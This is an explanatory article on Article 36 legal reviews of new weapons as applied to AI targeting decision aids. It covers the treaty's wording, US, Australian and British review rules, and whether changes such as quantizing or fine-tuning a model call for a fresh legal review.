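# Legal review of AI decision aids under the duty to vet new weapons

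## The duty to review new weapons and the AI systems in question

An Article 36 review, or weapons review, is a state's check on whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. It is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions and limits how states may fight one another. Most of international humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, applies only once fighting has begun, but Article 36 also applies in peacetime because it is meant to stop an unlawful weapon before any soldier has it.

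Armed forces now also use AI-based software to propose targets and plans to human commanders. Unlike a shell, which stays the same after it passes such a review, this software may behave differently after an update, on another chip or at a lower numerical precision. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers such software and, if it does, which changes require a second review.

### The words of the treaty

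Article 36 applies to a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" at four stages: study, development, acquisition and adoption. A party at any of these stages must find out whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds that party, would prohibit using the item "in some or all circumstances". The drafters left the key terms undefined, and much of the accepted interpretation comes from scholars and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation mandated by the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict.

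Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts research that a state pays a company or university to do as "study". He also includes surveillance software that a state first wanted for policing, from the moment officials decide it would be useful in war. A review at this stage can be light, but it should become more intensive at "development", when engineers build and test prototypes. "Acquisition" includes buying a finished product, and the ICRC says the buyer must do its own review and cannot simply rely on the legal views of the seller or another state. A defence ministry that licenses a commercial AI model therefore cannot treat the developer's assurances as its review, though it should get the developer's data. "Adoption" is entry into service, when a system that passed earlier reviews may need only a shorter one.

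A weapon is "new" if it is new to the state in question, so a forty-year-old rifle counts if the army has never owned one. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006) also treats an existing weapon as new after a modification that alters its function, or after the state that owns it joins a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality.

A "weapon" is usually understood as an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. "Means" of warfare also includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability, though states and scholars dispute that definition. A "method" is a way of using weapons or means. Buchan limits it to broad patterns of use, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by drone swarms, and excludes the tactics of particular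 units. Lawand includes tactics, rules of engagement and operating procedures. On her reading, a standing order that tells officers how to act on a computer's suggestions could fall under review.

The phrase "in some or all circumstances" covers two kinds of adverse finding. Poison is unlawful however a soldier uses it, so the reviewer must reject it. An incendiary weapon may be lawful against an empty building but unlawful against people. Buchan thinks a reviewer should approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use on structures and unoccupied vehicles.

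### Who must review

The treaty binds its parties, which numbered 174 in June 2024 (ICRC, 2024). Andorra's accession in June 2025, listed in the Dutch government's register of parties, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, brought the total to 175. The United States signed the treaty in 1977 but has never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Both review new weapons anyway, and the American procedure dates from 1974, three years before the Protocol.

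A state outside the treaty would have the same duty only under customary international law, which arises when states follow a practice widely and consistently because they believe the law requires it. The case for a customary duty rests on the very large number of parties to the treaty and on a forerunner of Article 36 in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. But few of those parties seem to carry out the reviews they agreed to. In 2006 the ICRC knew of nine states with review procedures, including the United States. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, later found at least twenty that had procedures or officially said they did.

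The conduct of states outside the treaty is especially important evidence of whether customary law requires reviews, because a party that reviews its weapons may only be meeting a treaty obligation. The United States told a Stockholm research institute that it regards reviews as a best practice but "does not consider customary law to require these reviews as such", according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023), a series from a law-of-war centre at West Point. In 2016, Israel described reviews as the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not call them a customary duty.

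The ICRC also relies on Article 1 of each Geneva Convention, which obliges states to respect humanitarian law and to ensure respect for it. It argues that a state can hardly do this without checking its weapons. Buchan accepts the argument, but only as a basis for checking before fielding that a weapon complies with humanitarian law. Article 36 also covers the earlier stages and every other branch of international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

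On this record, the claim that Article 36 is itself customary law looks weak. The two best-known states not party to the treaty still review new weapons, but they do so as a matter of policy and can therefore decide which kinds of equipment the reviews cover.

### How a review proceeds

The treaty sets out no procedure. The Guide of 2006 supplies one, and most later accounts follow it closely.

Reviewers first ask whether the item is a new weapon, means or method of warfare, since the duty applies only if it is. This question is quick to answer for a rifle, but it may be the hardest part of reviewing analytical software. When officials are unsure, Lawand advises them to refer the question to the review authority instead of settling it themselves.

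Next, reviewers look for a specific ban in the treaties the state has joined and in customary law. Such bans cover chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers, among other things. None of the treaties in the Guide's list concerns AI, and the ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* confirms that humanitarian law does not explicitly prohibit or regulate military AI. Reviewers of AI systems therefore do nearly all their work in the following step.

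If no specific ban applies, reviewers turn to the general rules. Some of these concern the nature of the weapon: it must not cause unnecessary suffering, for instance, or be incapable of striking one particular military target. Three others govern each attack, and they matter most for software that helps to choose targets:

- Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
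- Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions require commanders to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to keep harm to civilians to a minimum.

Commanders apply these three rules case by case, since a ministry lawyer reviewing a system cannot apply them to an attack that nobody has planned yet. The lawyer can instead judge whether the system can be used lawfully in the situations its buyers foresee. Lawand gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which may be difficult to use lawfully against a few military targets among many civilians.

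To judge that, the reviewer needs the facts listed in the Guide: a full technical description, the types of target, and the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including its failure rates. The ICRC recommends that the review authority have the power to order any tests it needs. The lawyers do not run the tests themselves, so the quality of their legal opinion depends on the quality of test and evaluation, the technical measurement of what a system does.

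For a weapon that no existing rule covers, the Guide adds one more standard, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". These phrases come from the Martens clause, a passage in the older treaties. Buchan thinks state practice does not support treating the clause as a separate test, and would use it only to help interpret the other rules.

At the end of a review, the authority can approve or reject the weapon, demand changes to it, or approve it with restrictions that then go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests it tells soldiers from civilians reliably at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less reliably at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist that restricts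 its use to the first set of conditions. Such an approval applies to the machine as tested, under the conditions of the tests.

Throughout, reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which Lawand quotes, a state need not "foresee or analyse all possible misuses of a weapon", since almost any weapon can be misused. But reviewers cannot assume ideal users. If officers will normally have a minute to look at each suggestion, the expected use includes only a minute's scrutiny.

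### From sensor data to a commander's choice

A decision aid, or AI decision-support system, is software that uses AI to inform a human military decision without carrying out the attack. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. In answers to common questions published in June 2026, the ICRC distinguishes the two by whether a person makes the decision. If a person does, software can feed information to a weapon system without being an autonomous weapon.

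AI decision aids combine satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts and mobile phone signals, which together amount to more than any staff could read. They search this data for patterns and present an analysis, a prediction or a recommendation. Some aids estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, and others suggest which munition to use.

The best-known examples are Israeli systems used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Buchan describes them from reports by journalists and Human Rights Watch. Lavender cross-references data about individuals and marks those it classes as suspected members of armed groups. Human analysts examine the names and pass recommendations to senior intelligence officers, who decide whom to target. Other officers then choose the time, place and weapon. Gospel is a similar system for buildings and other structures. A third system, Where's Daddy?,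 tracks marked individuals to their homes.

People make the final decision at every point in this chain, but software draws up the list they are deciding about, so a wrong entry already looks like a finding when they see it. The ICRC says that reviewers must take account of automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. It also warns that when several aids contribute to one decision, an error in the first can compound through the rest.

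Reviewers can set conditions on the use of a decision aid, much as they can for a gun. Buchan argues that reviewers of Where's Daddy? should warn commanders that strikes on homes risk excessive civilian harm, and should require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack. He also wants reviewers to urge commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present.

### Models, weights and configurations

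The part of a decision aid that recognises or recommends things is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The input might be a satellite image and the output the label "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.91. For a given image, the output depends on the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses to multiply and add up the values in the input. Developers set the weights by training the model, not by hand. They run the model on examples, measure its errors, adjust the weights slightly to reduce those errors, and repeat this very many times.

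The finished weights contain no readable rule for what counts as a launcher. Engineers can test the model but often cannot explain why it passes. Buchan worries that, without an explanation, a good record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement".

The owners of an existing model can change it in several ways. One is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model runs faster or on smaller hardware. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so converting from 16 bits to 4 rounds every weight to a much coarser scale. This shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to about 35, which can allow it to run on a single machine in a command post instead of in a data centre. Each rounding error is small, but it carries through all the calculations that follow.

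Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, such as pictures of vehicles from a new theatre of war. This intentional change to the model's weights can also change its answers on subjects that the new data did not include.

Other changes leave the weights as they are. Two chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round at different points, so the last digits of their results differ. An operator may lower the score at which the software flags a vehicle, or connect a new source of phone data. A configuration is one exact combination of weights, numerical precision, hardware, software, settings and connected data sources.

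Small numerical differences could change which vehicles an analyst sees. Suppose an aid flags every vehicle that scores above 0.900 as a possible launcher. The original model gives a certain lorry 0.898, so no analyst sees it. The lorry goes on the list when the quantized copy scores the same picture at 0.903. Whether such cases are common or rare would have to be measured.

Suppose that a ministry's lawyers approve the original model, running in a data centre, on condition that two analysts check every target it proposes. A year later, a brigade at the front runs a 4-bit copy, fine-tuned on local imagery, on its own machine. The product's name and purpose are the same and the two analysts are still there, but almost every weight is different. The ICRC recommends that states update a review whenever someone modifies a decision aid "in a manner that alters its function or effects". That test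 is sensible, but applying it requires measuring the effects, and the brigade may have skipped this because it assumed the copy was the same model. Is a reviewed model still what the lawyers reviewed when it runs in another configuration?

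## How the United States reviews weapons and AI

The United States has published fairly specific rules on modified weapons, so its procedures are a good place to try to answer that question. The rules belong to three separate processes. Military lawyers check whether a weapon is lawful, senior officials decide as a matter of policy whether the armed forces may have certain autonomous weapons, and testers measure whether a system works. The processes are easy to confuse because a single document, Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, refers to all three. (A directive is a standing order from the leadership of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.)

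### The lawyers' review

Two directives from 2020 require the legal review. Directive 2311.01, on the law of war, requires one for every new or modified weapon. Directive 5000.01, on the acquisition of equipment, requires that purchases comply with domestic and international law and that an authorised attorney carry out the review. Two army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, summarise both in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

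Each service reviews the weapons it acquires, and no central office does so, according to the Department of Defense's (2017) reply to a questionnaire from a Stockholm research institute. The Judge Advocate General, the army's chief uniformed lawyer, is responsible for the army's reviews, which the National Security Law Division conducts. Army Regulation 27-53, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (U.S. Army, 2019), sets the army's rules for weapons it develops, buys off the shelf or rushes into service, and also for cyber weapons. If the navy later buys a missile that army lawyers have approved, navy lawyers must review it again, though the services often share their legal opinions.

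The practice is older than any of these rules. During the First World War, army lawyers advised that newly designed armour-piercing ammunition was lawful. Pilots still hesitated to use it because they feared how the Germans would treat them if they were captured.

A reviewer today works from the department's *Law of War Manual*, which sets three questions:

1. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury?
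2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
3. Does it fall within a class of weapons that the law specifically prohibits?

The department reads the second question narrowly, treating a weapon as inherently indiscriminate only if its use would necessarily violate distinction or proportionality. A targeting tool that wrongly lists one vehicle in fifty would almost certainly pass, since officers could still use it lawfully by checking the list. According to the manual, questions of targeting law "generally are not determinative of the lawfulness of a weapon".

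If the answer to all three questions is no, the reviewer then considers any legal restrictions specific to that type of weapon and the concept of employment, which is the plan for how forces will use it. The reviewer should generally check that plan against the targeting rules. For AI this is probably the most valuable part of the review, because a lawyer could ask how often the software is wrong and how much time an officer has to check its output. In 2017 the navy required the command requesting a review to describe exactly how it would use the weapon and to compare the weapon's accuracy with that of similar weapons that lawyers had already reviewed.

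But the lawyer can only advise. Unlike the review authority in the ICRC's Guide, an American reviewer cannot attach conditions alone. The reviewer can recommend measures such as training or rules of engagement, which other officials issue through other procedures. The department generally keeps its legal advice confidential, so outsiders usually cannot find out whether lawyers reviewed a particular tool or what they advised.

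### Why many decision aids fall outside

Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, but the American rules require review only of "weapons or weapon systems", and the services have defined those words by physical effect. The army's 1979 regulation, still in force when the department answered the questionnaire, covered devices with "an intended effect of injuring, destroying, or disabling" enemy personnel or property. It counted a component as part of a weapon system only if the component itself directly caused injury or damage. The air force covered devices designed to kill, injure, disable or destroy. The navy and the air force excluded launch platforms such as aircraft, though they reviewed the weapons on board.

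A program that searches satellite images and lists likely rocket launchers does not injure anyone, so under the 1979 wording it would fall outside review even if every strike depended on it. The navy's definition was a little wider because it included the components a weapon needs to operate, and someone could argue that a modern missile needs targeting software. That argument is strongest when the software is built into the weapon and weakest when it runs in a headquarters that could send its list to any unit.

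According to McKee and Colclough's summary, Directive 5000.01 requires the acquisition of "information systems", like that of weapons, to be lawful. If the summary is right, the department may not buy an unlawful decision aid. But requiring a purchase to be lawful is weaker than requiring a lawyer to examine it first, and the Lieber Institute piece describes reviews only of weapons.

The rules on methods of warfare do not fill the gap either. In 2017, American policy did not specifically require review of new methods of warfare or military doctrine, although the Department of Defense said that lawyers reviewed them where appropriate. Senior operational commanders had to submit all their plans and rules of engagement to legal advisers. So a lawyer may well look at how a headquarters uses a decision aid, but as part of reviewing an operation, and perhaps without seeing the model's test results.

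This definition excludes a lot of software that affects who is attacked, before anyone has examined how the software performs. There is a separate dispute over whether the treaty's wording would allow a party to the Protocol to use the same definition.

### The senior officials' review

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment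 must also approve before fielding.

These senior officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They must also verify that lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review before development and a legal review before fielding. Because legal review is one of several requirements, a lawful weapon can still fail the others.

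Most weapons do not need these officials' approval. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and some defensive systems that operators supervise, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need, but the separate duty of legal review remains. Congress has since enacted a section that covers both legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons and notification of these waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

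Whether this directive covers a decision aid appears to depend on where the aid is installed. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" and for prioritising selected targets, as decision aids do. But the directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore requires testing and legal review of a target-listing program inside a launcher's fire controls, though apparently not of the same program on a headquarters server, where it could make the same mistakes.

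### Test and evaluation

Testing is the process that would detect a change in a model's behaviour. The military services test weapons covered by Directive 3000.09. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees testing during development, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for the realistic trials that come before fielding. The office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing AI.

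Testers have to establish whether the system works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and how likely it is to attack something its operators did not intend. The lawyer, not the testers, has to decide whether that error rate is lawful for the planned use.

The directive is written for software that changes often. Testers must confirm that a system's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and senior officials verify before fielding that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. This is sensible engineering, but it means the department is deliberately buying weapons that will soon differ from the ones its lawyers first reviewed.

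### Four rules about change

Each process has its own threshold for a second look, and the legal review has two.

As McKee and Colclough summarise it, Directive 2311.01 has the broadest requirement, a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Taken literally, that includes any software patch to a weapon.

Army Regulation 27-53 is more selective. According to the Lieber Institute piece, an alteration to a weapon already in service voids the first legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The National Security Law Division must then review the weapon again. The word "substantially" is open to interpretation. McKee and Colclough discuss an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them, which forces a software update within hours. They think the army should define a substantial modification more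 strictly and decide when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics calls for a new review. They also propose delegating some reviews to commands in the field. A brigade's engineers can hardly be expected to know when retraining requires a new review if a serving army lawyer and a West Point professor of law regard that as an open question.

The senior policy approval under Directive 3000.09 lapses when a modified autonomous weapon differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". A large change within the approved scope would therefore not end the approval, and a broadly worded approval, such as one for "a vehicle-recognition model", could cover many later models. The directive does not define "algorithms", so it is unclear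 whether new weights in an otherwise unchanged program count as a different algorithm.

The retesting rule is the most demanding of the four. After the first operational trials, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate testing to ensure they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers are to use automated tools whenever feasible. This is in effect a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check whether anything has become worse.

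The details suit conventional software better than a neural network, though. Testers must look for new "operating states", meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status. For example, a launcher might be searching, tracking or ready to fire, and an update that added a fourth state would need its own tests. A change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational trial of the whole system. Quantizing a model adds no states and doesn't change how the system moves between them, but the launcher may recognise a slightly different set of vehicles while searching. The general words about "other relevant changes" would cover that, but only if the testers think to compare the quantized model's answers with the original's.

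The directive's testing section also contains no instruction to send retest results to the lawyers. Elsewhere, the directive requires a legal review of an intended "modification" of these weapons, but somebody has to connect the retest to that requirement.

### The order to update Directive 3000.09

These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum on AI in national security. The new memorandum ordered that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that to keep up with AI. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures to ensure "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors".

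That last order matters for decision aids even though it does not mention them. In May 2026 the department had announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's summary of the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. A headquarters that can choose among several companies' models, and replace each when a better version comes out, will change configurations far more often than one that buys a single product and keeps it for ten years.

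The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard test methods, including methods for the "sustainment" of high-security systems, which could cover testing after updates. Contracts must also ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help a legal reviewer when a vendor replaces a model, because the government would know about the change, but it would not help when the army's own engineers make the change. The memorandum has no specific provision on legal review of weapons, only a general requirement that AI comply with applicable law.

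Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected in a 12 June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze how changes to the directive might increase the risks to American forces. His main worry was friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American troops. The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there after one such accident, so an adversary might try to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

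Two of Gallego's six questions explicitly concern decision aids. The senator asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire that results from AI targeting recommendations, and who was responsible for reducing the harm to civilians that such software could cause. The 2023 directive could not resolve either question for software that is not part of a weapon system, and the updated one could do so only with a wider scope.

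*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes something close to that. It argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update of the definitions. Others expect the memorandum to loosen controls. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Even under that provision, the person deciding could still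 be working from a list that no lawyer had reviewed.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. The Department of Defense appears to have published no updated directive by 5 December, and its General Counsel's list, *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*, still gives the January 2023 version. An unpublished update may exist. Meanwhile, the pressure to field autonomous systems has grown. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an internal memo of 30 November set October 2027 for it to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

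### From the data centre to a laptop

Suppose an army headquarters uses a program that searches drone footage for rocket launchers and lists the likely ones. Officers choose which to strike. The model runs in a data centre, and a unit that keeps losing its connection wants the program on a laptop. An engineer quantizes the model from 16 bits to 4 so it fits. Nobody retrains it, and the screen looks the same.

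If the program stands alone, the published rules require little. It is probably not a weapon under the services' definitions, so the original version may never have had a legal review, and the new copy does not need one either. The senior officials have no role, and Directive 3000.09's rule on retesting does not apply. NSPM-11's testing requirement does apply, since it covers all AI that the national security agencies adopt, but the memorandum leaves open whether a smaller copy of an existing model needs its own test.

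Now suppose the program is part of a rocket launcher's fire controls and an officer still picks every target. The launcher is then a semi-autonomous weapon system. It needs a legal review but no senior approval, and testers must examine any change made after the first operational trials. Directive 2311.01 seems to require a new review of the laptop version, because the weapon has been modified. The answer is less clear under the army regulation. The intended use is still to find launchers, although a lawyer could argue that use by two tired soldiers with a laptop differs from use by a full staff. The anticipated effects depend on how the quantized model performs.

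Suppose testers show both versions the same 1,000 civilian lorries, and the original wrongly lists 20 as launchers while the laptop version lists 35. Its false-alarm rate is 75 per cent, or 1.5 percentage points, higher than the original's, and lawyers could use either figure to argue about whether the effects have changed substantially. A new review might not stop the laptop version, since a tool with 35 errors in 1,000 is no more "inherently indiscriminate" than one with 20. The lawyer would help most by advising that soldiers check each entry against a second source.

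If the launcher could fire at listed vehicles without waiting for an officer, it would be an autonomous weapon, and the original version would have needed both senior approvals. The quantized version would need them again only if its algorithms differed enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The three senior officials might reasonably say that 15 extra errors matter much more when no officer checks the list. But before they or the lawyers could consider this, someone would have to run both models on the same footage and report the difference. The engineer who made the quantized copy might not think to do so, because he or she may have seen it only as a way to fit the program on a laptop.

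## What other states have published about their reviews

Most governments have not published whether or how they review weapons. In most countries, an engineer who shrank the same model to fit the same laptop would therefore find no published rule on whether to consult a lawyer. The figure usually quoted for states known to review weapons is fewer than 20, slightly below Jevglevskaja's count of at least 20. Even if all 20 were parties to Additional Protocol I, they would make up about one in nine of its parties.

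These numbers measure what states disclose more than what they do, so they leave out a state that reviews every weapon in secret but include one with a rule that nobody follows. Joining the Protocol does not predict much about a state's reviews either. Ukraine's delegate told a UN expert group in September 2026 that some parties have no review procedure while some states outside the Protocol have effective ones, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks.

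To encourage governments to share their practice, Australia hosted expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons in Sydney in March 2023 and April 2024, and convened a third in Geneva in March 2025. The second drew governmental and non-governmental experts from eight states, including New Zealand and Norway, according to the meeting's report, which the law blog post barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024) quotes. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that government experts spent the first day in Geneva presenting their national practice. They covered both autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence-enabled capabilities", a phrase broad enough to include decision aids. Sharing is voluntary, so the states that present are likely to be those with a procedure they are content to show.

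### Australia

Australia's Department of Defence requires staff to involve its lawyers, Defence Legal, in any decision on "new or materially modified weapons, means and methods of warfare". The rule, released under a freedom-of-information request from 2020–21, covers every formal decision point in a planned study, development or purchase. Lawyers must review each item before it enters service. The rule also binds contractors if their contracts require them to follow it.

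Australia's rule repeats the treaty's phrase "means and methods", so it is wider than the American definitions, which are based on physical effect. An Australian officer who wants to buy a program that lists likely rocket launchers therefore cannot rule out a legal review just because software injures nobody. The officer has to consider whether the program is a means of warfare, and it makes sense to ask a lawyer.

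Australia's 2024 guide to legal review covers the possible outcomes of a review, the conditions reviewers can attach to a weapon's use, and the review of autonomous weapons throughout their life cycle. Conditions could be more useful than the word "materially" when a unit changes a model. Suppose lawyers approved a targeting program on condition that two analysts check every entry. A brigade that runs a smaller, quantized copy with only one operator would break that condition whether or not quantization is a material modification.

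The newest Australian document is the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), released in March 2026. It applies to all AI that the department and the armed forces use, "including frontier models", from research to decommissioning, but its passage on Article 36 covers only "AI in a weapon system". For those systems, staff must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" during study, development, acquisition or adoption, and the advice determines whether a review is necessary and at what stage or stages.

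That passage does not mention decision aids, although the department plainly has them in mind elsewhere. The first use of AI the policy lists is making sense of growing volumes of data to improve "strategic, operational and tactical decision making". For such software, the policy gives only the general instruction that staff must consider any legal obligations that may apply to putting AI into a technology or using it. An Australian decision aid can still reach an Article 36 review, but only through the older rule on means and methods, and only if someone recognises it as a means or method of warfare. A project officer who read the 2026 policy alone could reasonably conclude that Article 36 concerns only people who buy weapons.

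The policy is stronger on tracking who is responsible. Every AI capability must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for it in its current stage. That officer must document and accept the technology's risks, limitations and controls, and must pass on the documents before another officer takes over. The department must also keep a "clear chain of custody". This would help a legal reviewer find out what earlier testers had learned. But the duty to hand over documents arises when the officer changes, and the model may change under the same officer. If the same officer stays in charge when an engineer converts the weights to 4 bits, no handover takes place.

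Other parts of the policy could catch the change. It requires AI to perform reliably "against well-defined use cases" and calls for test and evaluation and "ongoing assurance". An officer who followed these requirements would test the smaller copy. But the policy does not specify how much the results must differ before the officer has to go back to the lawyers.

### The United Kingdom, continental Europe and Israel

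In a 2016 paper on its weapon reviews, the United Kingdom said that the Ministry of Defence reviews a weapon again after any change in its use or capability, and that it reviews equipment even if other states already have it in service. A commercial AI model that allied armies already use would therefore still need a British review if it counted as a means of warfare.

"Any change in use or capability" is a low threshold. Moving a program from a fully staffed headquarters to a vehicle with two soldiers changes its use, and running without a connection to a data centre is arguably a new capability. Under that wording, the laptop copy should go back to the lawyers whether or not it makes more mistakes, and they might also have to review many trivial updates.

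British diplomats have more recently preferred a higher threshold. In the September 2026 talks, the UK's delegate proposed a review of changes that have a "material impact" on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate argued that materiality is "more familiar within the discipline of legal review" than the chair's wording. The two positions may be compatible, since lawyers could glance at every change and write a new opinion only about the material ones. A busy office would probably work that way anyway. But the commander or the engineer decides what the lawyers see, and a commander told to report "any change" will report more changes than a commander told to report only "material" ones.

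A 2017 joint paper by the Netherlands and Switzerland discusses components that are integral to a weapon. That description clearly fits a recognition model inside a missile, since the missile cannot find its target without it, but it fits less clearly a program at headquarters whose output could go to any of several batteries, each of which could fire on information from another source. If "integral" means that the weapon cannot operate without the component, most decision aids are not integral.

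Belgium gives the review of new weapons to a standing commission. Germany treats cyber tools separately and reviews them within operational planning. This makes sense when a tool is built for one operation, because the planners know the target and the likely side effects, while a reviewer at the ministry would have to guess. The approach would suit decision aids less well. A team planning a single strike can ask whether the intelligence behind it is sound, but will rarely see enough of a program's output to notice that the program now misidentifies 35 lorries in 1,000 instead of 20.

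Israel's practice would be the most informative, given its reported use of Lavender and Gospel. But its best-known public position, a 2016 statement supporting reviews, came seven years before the war with Hamas and does not show whether lawyers reviewed either system or what they counted as a change.

The published rules on modified weapons can be compared most directly for Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

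| State | What the review covers | Change that calls for another review | Who reviews | Position of decision aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Weapons, means and methods of warfare | A material modification | The defence department's lawyers | Not named in the AI policy's passage on Article 36, but may count as a means of warfare |
| United Kingdom | Weapons, means and methods, including equipment already in service elsewhere | Any change in use or capability | The Ministry of Defence | Covered if they count as a means or method of warfare |
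| United States (army) | Weapons and weapon systems | A substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects | The National Security Law Division | Mostly outside, unless they form part of a weapon |

The differences in the third column may be smaller in practice than they look. "Material" and "substantial" both leave the decision to judgement, and an American lawyer could call substantial what an Australian would call material. The second column probably matters more, because the threshold for reviewing a decision aid again never applies if the aid doesn't enter the process in the first place.

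### Two political pledges

States have also made joint statements about military AI that mention legal review. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to take appropriate steps, "such as legal reviews", to ensure that they use military AI lawfully. It covers military AI generally, including decision aids. For systems that keep learning or updating, it calls for processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Directive 3000.09 sets almost the same standard for retesting American autonomous weapons. Both texts treat this as part of testing, and neither connects it to a new legal review.

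The Blueprint for Action, which came out of a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, encourages states to develop effective procedures for legal review. It is not legally binding and sets no threshold for when a modified system needs review.

The Australian Department of Defence says that its AI policy implements both pledges. The pledges cover military AI in general, but the policy applies its instruction on Article 36 only to AI in weapon systems. It leaves other military AI to general duties of lawfulness and testing.

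### The expert group's draft on modified systems

The most detailed international text on modified AI systems comes from the expert group in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The group's 2023 mandate was to draft by consensus the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. It met formally for 30 days over three years, mostly debating a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair repeatedly revised.

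The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), has two provisions on review. One repeats the wording of Article 36 for these weapons and encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily. The other calls for states to review any further development or modification that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects.

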